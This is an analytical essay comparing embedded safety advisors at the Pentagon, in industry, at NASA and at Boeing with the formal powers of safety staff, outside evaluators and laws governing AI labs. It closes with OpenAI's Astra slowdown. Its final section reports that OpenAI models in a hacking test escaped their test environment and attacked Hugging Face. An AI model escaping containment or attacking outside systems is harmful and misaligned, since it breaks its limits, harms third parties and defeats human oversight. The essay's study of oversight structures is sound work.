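In April 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he had ended the department's Women, Peace and Security program. The program encouraged commanders to consider how gender affected local people and their own forces when planning operations, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. GIWPS's *The Pentagon's Making a Serious Mistake, and America's Security will be Impacted* reports that Hegseth wrote that the program "overburdens our commanders and troops" and distracts from fighting wars. C-FAM, a conservative advocacy group, argued that the program conflicted with President Trump's promises to end diversity initiatives and "gender ideology", according to The Persistent. However, Trump had signed the Women, Peace and Security Act in his first term.

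Hegseth's complaint about the burden deserves an answer. The early NATO directives gave a single advisor duties ranging from intelligence and logistics to recruitment and training, and each duty takes up other people's time. After more than a decade, supporters still could not point to a measured effect on operations. The advisors may have had effects that were not measured, but a commander short of staff could reasonably ask for more evidence than testimonials.

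Senior commanders disagreed with Hegseth. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, obtained a memo that the Joint Staff sent two weeks before the announcement, based on input from the leaders of the combatant commands. Nearly all the commands recommended keeping the program and said it benefited national security. Like the commanders' defense of the civilian harm program, their support carries more weight than praise from advisors, but it is weak evidence about the advisors' effect on decisions. The commands were judging the whole program, and their own gender advisors may have helped draft the replies. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, said every combatant commander who visited her office had described the program as a strategic advantage, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cancels women’s leadership program despite past Trump support*.

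It is unclear how many advisors lost their posts. George and colleagues report that the department had specialists in each combatant command before the cuts. GIWPS's *The Future of Women, Peace and Security Belongs to America’s Allies* reports that a January 2025 executive order against diversity programs led to pauses in the work and reviews of the staff. Polity's *Women bring vital experience to African peacekeeping missions* (2026) describes the US termination as part of a wider backlash that has put financial pressure on countries to favor security spending over gender equality commitments.

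No one appears to have documented an operation that went differently because a US gender advisor was missing. Such an effect would be hard to isolate because the department removed its senior lawyers and began cutting its civilian harm staff in the same year. Work had also stopped for the people best placed to notice a missed warning about women's safety. NATO has kept its advisors, and its *IMS Office of the Gender Advisor* (2026), a page updated in August, describes an office that still advises the alliance's military staff on missions and operations.

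## Safety officers at work and in accident inquiries

Few managers would say that safety doesn't matter, so safety officers seldom have to defend their subject as gender advisors do, but they still struggle to change decisions. Researchers have watched safety officers at work and asked managers what persuades them, and accident investigators have traced who warned whom before some well-known disasters.

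### How safety officers spend their time

In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months about their current tasks. A researcher also observed the work for more than 240 hours. The study relied on a distinction from *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) between "safety work", which a company does to manage safety, and the prevention of injuries, which that work may or may not achieve.

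The researchers sorted safety work into four kinds. Demonstrated work shows outsiders, such as regulators, that the company manages safety. Social work expresses a commitment to safety inside the company, administrative work produces rules and records, and physical work changes equipment or working conditions. The safety professionals concentrated on demonstrated, social and administrative work. The researchers found no work directed at reducing risks to workers, and the professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. Line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice.

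Twelve people are a small sample, and the finding depends on how the researchers judged the purpose of each task. Some useful work may also have no stated purpose. In Safety Labs by Slice's *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, Provan described a senior safety manager whose most valuable work each week was about 20 private conversations that passed on information and headed off problems. The company could not see those conversations, but it noticed when a report was a day late.

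Still, the result fits what safety professionals report about themselves. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 5,495 of them in 12 countries. Most did the same 22 tasks, including checking compliance, writing procedures and investigating accidents.

Line managers prevail partly because they have the authority to decide. Safety officers usually decide what safety training people need and how to classify an incident, Provan told Safety Labs by Slice, and some sign off on projects at set stages. They rarely have a say in which contractor gets a job, how a site is laid out or how many people work a shift, though all of these affect safety. Companies in hazardous industries employ only about one safety professional for every 100 to 500 other staff, so most decisions happen without one.

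Even a safety officer who hears about a decision in time may not be in the meeting. In a French survey cited by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, 44% of safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings. The Network also describes a Quebec study in which managers regularly asked safety staff about specific technical matters but rarely about larger choices, such as which machinery to buy.

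Safety advice is also easier to overrule than legal advice. In *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?*, an episode of Provan and Rae's podcast The Safety of Work, Rae points out that a lawyer can say what the law is and leave the business decision to others. A safety officer has no such separate domain, because nearly every safety decision is also an operational, engineering or financial one, so a line manager can claim to know as much about it as the advisor does.

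### Wanting influence and authority at once

In *Benefactor or burden*, Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018) interviewed safety professionals at an energy company about how they saw their role. All 13 thought good relationships with managers mattered more than formal authority, according to The Safety of Work, but they still wanted authority to fall back on when persuasion failed. They believed that line managers were responsible for safety, and that they themselves had a moral duty to "draw the line" when a manager's decision was unsafe.

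In practice, it is hard for safety officers to enforce rules and also keep a good relationship with managers. The Safety and Health Innovation Network reports that its interviewees could cite laws and policies to make a manager act, but expected this to damage the relationship and make the manager harder to influence later. Danish construction safety coordinators, whose role is legally required, described a similar tension between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser". They too felt obliged to stop work they considered unsafe.

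Because all 13 interviewees worked for the same company, their shared beliefs may come from the company rather than the profession. Provan was also a safety professional, which probably helped the interviewees speak freely but could have affected which statements seemed important.

An earlier review, *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017), covered more than 100 publications and found little empirical research on what safety professionals do. It describes four ways for them to deal with colleagues, depending on whether they have the right to decide and how firmly they hold their view:

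| | Few decision rights | More decision rights |
|---|---|---|
| Firm view of the answer | Challenge | Authority |
| Flexible view of the answer | Influence | Alliance |

Provan argues that many safety officers are stuck in challenge, where one side has to lose, and should move towards influence by staying open to other ways of reaching the same level of safety. Officers with sign-off authority can be flexible too. In an example Provan gave Safety Labs by Slice, a project meets nine of the ten conditions for going ahead, and insisting on the tenth would ruin its budget. If leaving that condition unmet adds little risk, the officer can sign anyway and will have more influence with the team next time.

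This advice is sensible for a single decision. But an officer who regularly makes such exceptions may stop noticing how much risk they add up to, and a manager may learn that they can always negotiate the tenth condition.

### What persuades a manager

Madigan and colleagues studied how Australian safety professionals try to influence managers above them. In their first study, from 2021, the professionals described ten tactics, including storytelling, coaching and building a coalition. They most often used rational persuasion, which usually meant presenting a business case or research evidence. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, if that failed, they commonly turned to "legitimating", which means telling the manager that a law or company policy requires what they are proposing.

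In *Differences between managers’ and safety professionals’ perceptions of upwards influence attempts*, Madigan, Way and Johnstone (2022) found that both groups thought rational persuasion worked best and legitimating worst, although both said that safety professionals used legitimating often, as one of the researchers told Safety+Health's *On Research*. They also named the same four things that help a safety professional influence a manager: knowledge of health and safety, experience, personal skills and an understanding of the organization.

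Legitimating, or citing the rules, may look worse than it is. If safety professionals do it mainly after an argument has failed, they use it on the most reluctant managers and in the hardest cases. Managers with a command-and-control style also seemed to prompt more pressure and more citing of rules, so a poor relationship may cause the tactic as well as result from it. The study measured what people thought of each tactic, but a manager may resent an appeal to the law and still obey it. To find out whether the tactic changes decisions, researchers would have to record what each manager intended to do before the conversation, as laboratory studies of advice do.

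Some safety officers avoid open argument. Thibault Daudigeos found that safety officers at a large French construction company chose financial, legal or moral arguments to suit the listener and controlled how information about incidents reached managers. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, they also made friends in purchasing and design who could get them into meetings, and used the company's buying power to change how subcontractors worked. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they gained some real authority without any formal authority. An acceptance rate would miss most of this influence, because a subcontractor that changes its practices to win a contract is not accepting a recommendation.

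### Testing the case for a central reporting line

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The refinery had a process safety manager, whose job concerned fires, explosions and leaks rather than everyday injuries. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* explains that this manager had no reporting link to the corporate vice president for health and safety and had difficulty raising concerns beyond the site. The vice president's department wrote safety standards but had no part in making sure refineries met them.

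The sociologist Andrew Hopkins blamed BP's decentralized structure. Warnings went up through managers with commercial priorities, who could discount them before anyone more senior heard them. Hopkins proposed giving technical and safety specialists an independent reporting line, through which they could quickly take a dispute to the chief executive.

For *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, a thesis at the Australian National University, Balu interviewed 30 safety professionals from nine Australian resources companies. They typically could not do their jobs within their official roles, so they challenged the limits of those roles or worked around them. Balu concluded that organisational structure affects whether safety-critical details reach decision-makers, but that leaders' support, management systems and personal credibility can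 also raise or lower these professionals' influence.

Balu's finding about leaders weakens the case that the reporting line is decisive, because a chief executive can change the reporting structure and also decides which subjects get attention. The interviews measured perceived influence, and specialists have an interest in saying they need more senior positions. Balu's evidence therefore supports Hopkins's account of how warnings get lost, but it can't show how many accidents a different structure would prevent.

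*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo, describes three situations at an oil and gas company in which decentralization contributed to a bad outcome. Because Hopkins is one of the researchers and all three cases ended badly, they illustrate the theory more than they test it. Part 2 proposes a compromise in which experts work at each site but answer to senior specialists outside its chain of command. US military lawyers have a similar arrangement, although the commanders they advise still influence their promotion.

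The Safety and Health Innovation Network cites only one comparison of accident rates by reporting line in construction, a 2002 US study by Jimmie Hinze. It found that projects had more accidents on average when the safety professional reported to the site manager than when that person reported to a senior safety manager or to head office. Confounding is as much a problem here as in the comparisons between firms with and without safety staff.

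### Challenger: nobody from safety on the call

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of each booster. GlobalSpec reports that the forecast for liftoff was no more than 26°F, and that hot gas had badly eroded the seals on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F. The engineers had less than an hour to assemble their data.

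Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, questioned the recommendation in a teleconference. The data were incomplete, and a launch in warm weather had also damaged the seals. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

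Before the Challenger launch, the engineers could object, but their own managers overruled them, and the most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The team that made key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either. The commission also criticized a management structure that let flight safety problems bypass key shuttle managers.

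It is uncertain whether a safety officer on the call would have stopped the launch. The officer would have added little expertise, because the Thiokol engineers already knew more about the seals. But an officer with the right to escalate could have told the senior launch officials that the people who built the boosters had objected.

On the Commission's recommendation, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. This gave safety staff a way to raise concerns with the agency's leadership, but the Columbia accident later showed that it had done much less for the safety staff who worked with the shuttle program every day.

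### Columbia: safety staff in the room

A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing shortly after launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but the mission's managers dropped the request because they did not consider them necessary. The engineers had to show why they needed the photographs, but could not prove the damage was dangerous without them. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

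Unlike before Challenger, safety staff were in the meetings before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that they had gone along with the program's analysis instead of questioning it independently. The board stressed that the shuttle program paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, and that the headquarters safety office had no direct authority over the program's safety staff. After Challenger, the problem had seemed to be placement, but Columbia showed that an advisor can be present and still add nothing to what the team already thinks.

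The board couldn't prove that the safety staff kept quiet because of who paid them. The staff also depended on the program's engineers for information, and foam had hit earlier shuttles without destroying one. An independently paid safety officer who knew the same history might also have accepted the analysis.

David Woods, an engineer who studied how NASA might redesign its safety organization after the accident, described a tension between involvement and independence that any design would have to handle. Provan explained to Safety Labs by Slice that safety staff must be involved enough to understand the work and independent enough to see it differently.

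### NASA's technical authorities

The Columbia board recommended an independent authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. It also recommended that headquarters control and pay for the program's safety staff. NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer in 2005 and soon afterward spread it among engineering, safety and medical specialists at its centers. These technical authorities work alongside the programs but are funded separately and can take a disagreement up to the administrator.

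In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might come off part of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He argued that the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter in the International Space Station if they found damage. Scolese and O'Connor did not contest the decision, and Discovery flew safely that July.

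Under the new system, the objection reached the person with the authority to decide, which had not happened with Challenger, but it did not change the launch decision. The safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, because a launch with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster would also usually succeed.

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, but leaked helium and lost several thrusters on the way. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring them home safely. In August NASA announced that the capsule would return empty, citing uncertainty about the thrusters and a lack of agreement among its experts. NASA thus treated disagreement among its experts as a reason for caution, whereas before the Challenger launch in 1986 the engineers had effectively had to prove that launching was unsafe.

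Starliner also shows that the reforms did not fully solve the problem. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and Administrator Jared Isaacman blamed decision-making and leadership as well as the hardware. Provan was more favorable, calling the way NASA now runs its safety staff "incredible", but had also done some work with the agency.

### Boeing: certifying your employer's aircraft

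The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and aircraft on its behalf. Unlike most embedded advisors, these employees have the right to sign off, but the manufacturer pays them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to that sensor failing, but Boeing kept the design. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

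A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the authorized employees had not alerted the FAA to potential safety problems they knew about. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey predates both crashes, so hindsight can't have shaped the answers, but it doesn't show which approvals the pressure changed.

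Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that strengthened the FAA's oversight of these employees, prohibited interference with their work and ordered an expert review of safety culture. The review panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganized the management of the authorized employees, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

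In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for Boeing safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized colleague to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This suggests that such pressure continued well after the law changed. It doesn't show whether the pressure had become rarer, since closer oversight could also bring more cases to light. In May 2025, the FAA had renewed Boeing's permission to use its own employees for such sign-offs for three years.

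### An engineer in every nuclear control room

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Nobody in the control room had the job of standing back and asking whether the readings were consistent, so there was no advisor for those in charge to overrule.

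The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every plant to have a shift technical advisor available at all times. The advisor needed a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, and had to learn how the plant would behave in an accident. The advisor helped the shift supervisor diagnose problems but did not operate the controls, and so had time to think. The NRC intended the post as an interim measure until operators had better training and control rooms had better displays.

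In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to merge the post with that of a senior operator who had the necessary education, and said it preferred this arrangement. The merger made sense because a separate advisor might have little operating experience and therefore little standing with the crew, while a supervisor with an engineering education could act on a diagnosis at once. But a supervisor has many other duties in an emergency, and the post was originally meant to provide someone free of them.

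It is hard to tell whether the advisors improved decisions, because they arrived at all US plants at about the same time, leaving none without them for comparison. The industry was also introducing better simulators and new emergency procedures that told operators how to respond to symptoms even if they did not know the cause. Any of these changes could explain better handling of later incidents. Comparing plants with separate and combined posts would be more informative, although the plants chose which to have.

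### Accidents that never happened

Investigators can establish who was in a meeting and what they said, but they choose their cases by outcome, which can be misleading. Suppose a company plans 1,000 launches, of which 10 would end in disaster. Its safety advisor objects to 100 launches, including 8 of those 10. Managers overrule half of those 8 objections and half of the other 92.

| | Doomed launches | Safe launches |
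|---|---|---|
| Advisor objects, managers cancel | 4 | 46 |
| Advisor objects, managers launch | 4 | 46 |
| Advisor does not object | 2 | 898 |

Investigators find that managers ignored a warning before four of six accidents. However, managers who overrule the advisor are right 46 times out of 50, and the advisor has also prevented four accidents that no inquiry will examine. Someone who read only the accident reports might see overruling the advisor as the main cause of disaster. They would overrate each individual warning and give the advisor no credit for the accidents prevented.

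Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Hopkins studied an Australian coal mine that had passed many audits before a fatal explosion in the 1990s. Provan told Safety Labs by Slice that Hopkins had concluded that any experienced visitor with a blank sheet of paper could have found the main problems in half a day. Hopkins may be right, but he already knew which problems had mattered when he reached that conclusion.

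The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to avoid this trap when she reexamined the Challenger decision. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that she had expected to find misconduct, and that she went through 160 of the Commission's interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material and conducted new interviews. She concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept more and more damage to the seals because each flight returned safely, which she called the normalization of deviance. If that is right, a safety officer who had attended all the earlier reviews might have come to accept the damage too.

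Inquiries into flights that end without deaths could correct some of this bias. NASA's investigation of Starliner is an example, because the astronauts came home safely in another spacecraft and the empty capsule landed intact. But one safe landing is not enough to tell whether the experts who opposed carrying a crew were right.

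## The formal powers of safety staff in AI labs

NASA's technical authorities can take an objection up to the agency's administrator. AI labs set out who may object, and to whom, in their frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The labs write these rules themselves and can change them quickly; Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

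### OpenAI: one body recommends and another can halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, including further training. Version 2 dates from April 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

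Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, technical staff test a model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and its recommendations can range from approving the release to asking for more tests or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

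OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the lowest level of formal authority. Under the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework has no procedure for sending an individual member's dissent to the board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of outside directors, sits above the company's leadership. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. OpenAI said at the time that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI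 restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

That is stop authority, but the committee's members are not embedded in the company, and they learn about a model largely from the executives whose decisions they review. An objection might never reach them, as happened before the Challenger launch. The committee's power also depends on an agreement that could change. One critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it interfered with a stock market listing.

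### Anthropic: an officer who decides with the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Each report goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff criticize the draft, and usually trusted outsiders do too.
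3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the directors.

A safety researcher's written dissent can reach the board, but usually only after the decision. Risk Reports don't accompany every release. Between reports, the main check is that the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed.

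The Responsible Scaling Officer has sign-off authority, a stronger power than any safety employee has under OpenAI's framework. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, or for who appoints or removes the officer. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of violations. Employees can send these reports to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer's conduct. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

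This gives every employee a kind of escalation right, but only for breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a release is too dangerous, even though it follows the policy, can only criticize the draft. In July 2026 Anthropic also reduced the number of people who can do so with full information. It had promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the others.

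Since April 2026, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Both the Trust and the board must also approve any report that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. In a competitive industry this argument could come up often, but the policy does not specify who judges whether a report relies on it enough to need the Trust's approval.

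The Trust's other power is over who sits on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that in early October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant, and that the chief executive could break ties. If the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, the decision would have gone to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was one of the other three.

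Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, keeps the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board and gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Before the filing, Fortune reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement.

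A major change to Anthropic's policy in February 2026 affects what its safety staff can argue. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that unconditional promise, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

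An employee could once point to a missing safeguard and a rule that required a pause. Now the same employee usually has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, which the chief executive can claim to judge equally well. The leadership can still choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it did so in November 2026, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models.

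### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's policy relies mainly on sign-off by an internal committee. Under version 2 of its framework, from February 2025, Google could not make a model with dangerous capabilities generally available until a corporate governance body had accepted the written argument that it was safe. The framework named three internal councils that might review Google's plans.

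Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, so it has no equivalent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation above it.

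Meta's February 2025 framework left the final judgment about risk to senior decision-makers. In August 2025, xAI published a plan to name a "risk owner" for each area of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Neither document created an outside body with power over releases.

### Outside evaluators with desks inside the labs

In September 2026, several AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised outsiders access similar to that of employees.

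In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

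OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings) and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

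Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms:

- The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI.
- OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
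- Transluce can take a dispute over its conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the complete findings.

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the program much more restrictive than OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

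Even so, these visitors have a direct route to the committee that can halt a release, which the Safety Advisory Group does not have in writing. None of the published terms gives the visitors a say in the release itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

### Who appoints and pays them

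| Role | Strongest written power | Level of authority | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards and releases | Speaking only | The company's leadership, in the 2023 version |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Stop authority | The OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves development and releases with the chief executive | Sign-off | No published rule |
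| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Sign-off in that case only | The trustees |
| Other Anthropic safety staff | Criticize drafts and report breaches | Escalation right for breaches only | The company |
| Google DeepMind's review bodies | Accept or reject the argument that a model is safe | Sign-off by committee | Google |
| Transluce's evaluators at OpenAI | Publish findings and take disputes to the committee | Escalation right | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval |

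The labs employ their own safety staff. Neither Anthropic's policy nor version 2 of OpenAI's has rules on who appraises these employees or sets their pay. Both companies pay staff partly in shares, so safety employees stand to gain from a successful product. A disaster would hurt the share price, but a delayed release is more certain to cost money.

Anthropic's rules against this conflict are stricter for outside reviewers than for its own staff. An external reviewer of a Risk Report, and everyone above that reviewer in their organization, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The policy sets no similar rule for the employees who write the report or for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic. The trustees are more like the outside reviewers, since they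 own no shares in Anthropic and choose new trustees themselves, as they did with the economist Ben Bernanke in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Fear of losing pay can also silence people who have left. OpenAI once threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped those terms in May 2024 after journalists exposed them. Anthropic promises in its policy that no non-disparagement agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

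### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but each company chooses its own.

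SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to someone senior inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. This gives safety staff a legal way to bypass the chief executive. Outside evaluators probably don't get the same protection, because they are not the lab's employees.

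The law may not cover the powers described in the voluntary policies. Anthropic says in its policy that it meets legal requirements such as SB 53 through separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has its own section on who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) says the older *Preparedness Framework* includes practices beyond what the law requires. A lab that ignored its own safety officer might therefore break its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

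New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a lab had followed its own procedure, including any required signature.

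The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) has the most detailed rules on roles inside a company. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must make specific people responsible for four tasks: overseeing risk at board level, managing the risks of each model, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is done properly. They must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. They should also let staff challenge decisions, and set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and leave risk assessors sufficiently independent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

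Neither these laws nor the Code gives anyone inside a lab the right to stop a release. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, but it acts from outside the company and often only once the model is on the market. The closest thing to an individual right is the Responsible Scaling Officer's power of approval, which comes from a policy that Anthropic's board can amend after consulting the Trust.

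## Whether AI lab safety staff have changed decisions

Labs publish their safety rules but rarely disclose who argued for what before a release. The fullest public record of safety concerns delaying a model is from OpenAI's Astra in August 2026, and even there OpenAI described the evidence without naming the people who pressed for the delay.

### The Astra slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week later. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

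Astra had no part in the attack. But on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On August 28 it restarted a large training run it had held back, and on September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, with tight limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a lab delaying a model because of cyber concerns.

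A spokesperson told Forlini that the release was delayed by some weeks because everything stopped after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI then took extra time for safety. The initial stop is weak evidence of advisors' influence, since an attack on another company would probably have forced some kind of pause even at a lab with no safety staff. The Critical rating is better evidence, because someone had to run the tests and report an unwelcome result, and the rating triggered safeguards that the framework requires during development.

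OpenAI credited "expert assessments" as well as its tests, but did not name the experts or the person who decided. Chief executive Sam Altman makes such decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, so the testers and the group probably argued for slowing down. But OpenAI has not published the group's recommendation, and Altman may have decided before receiving it.

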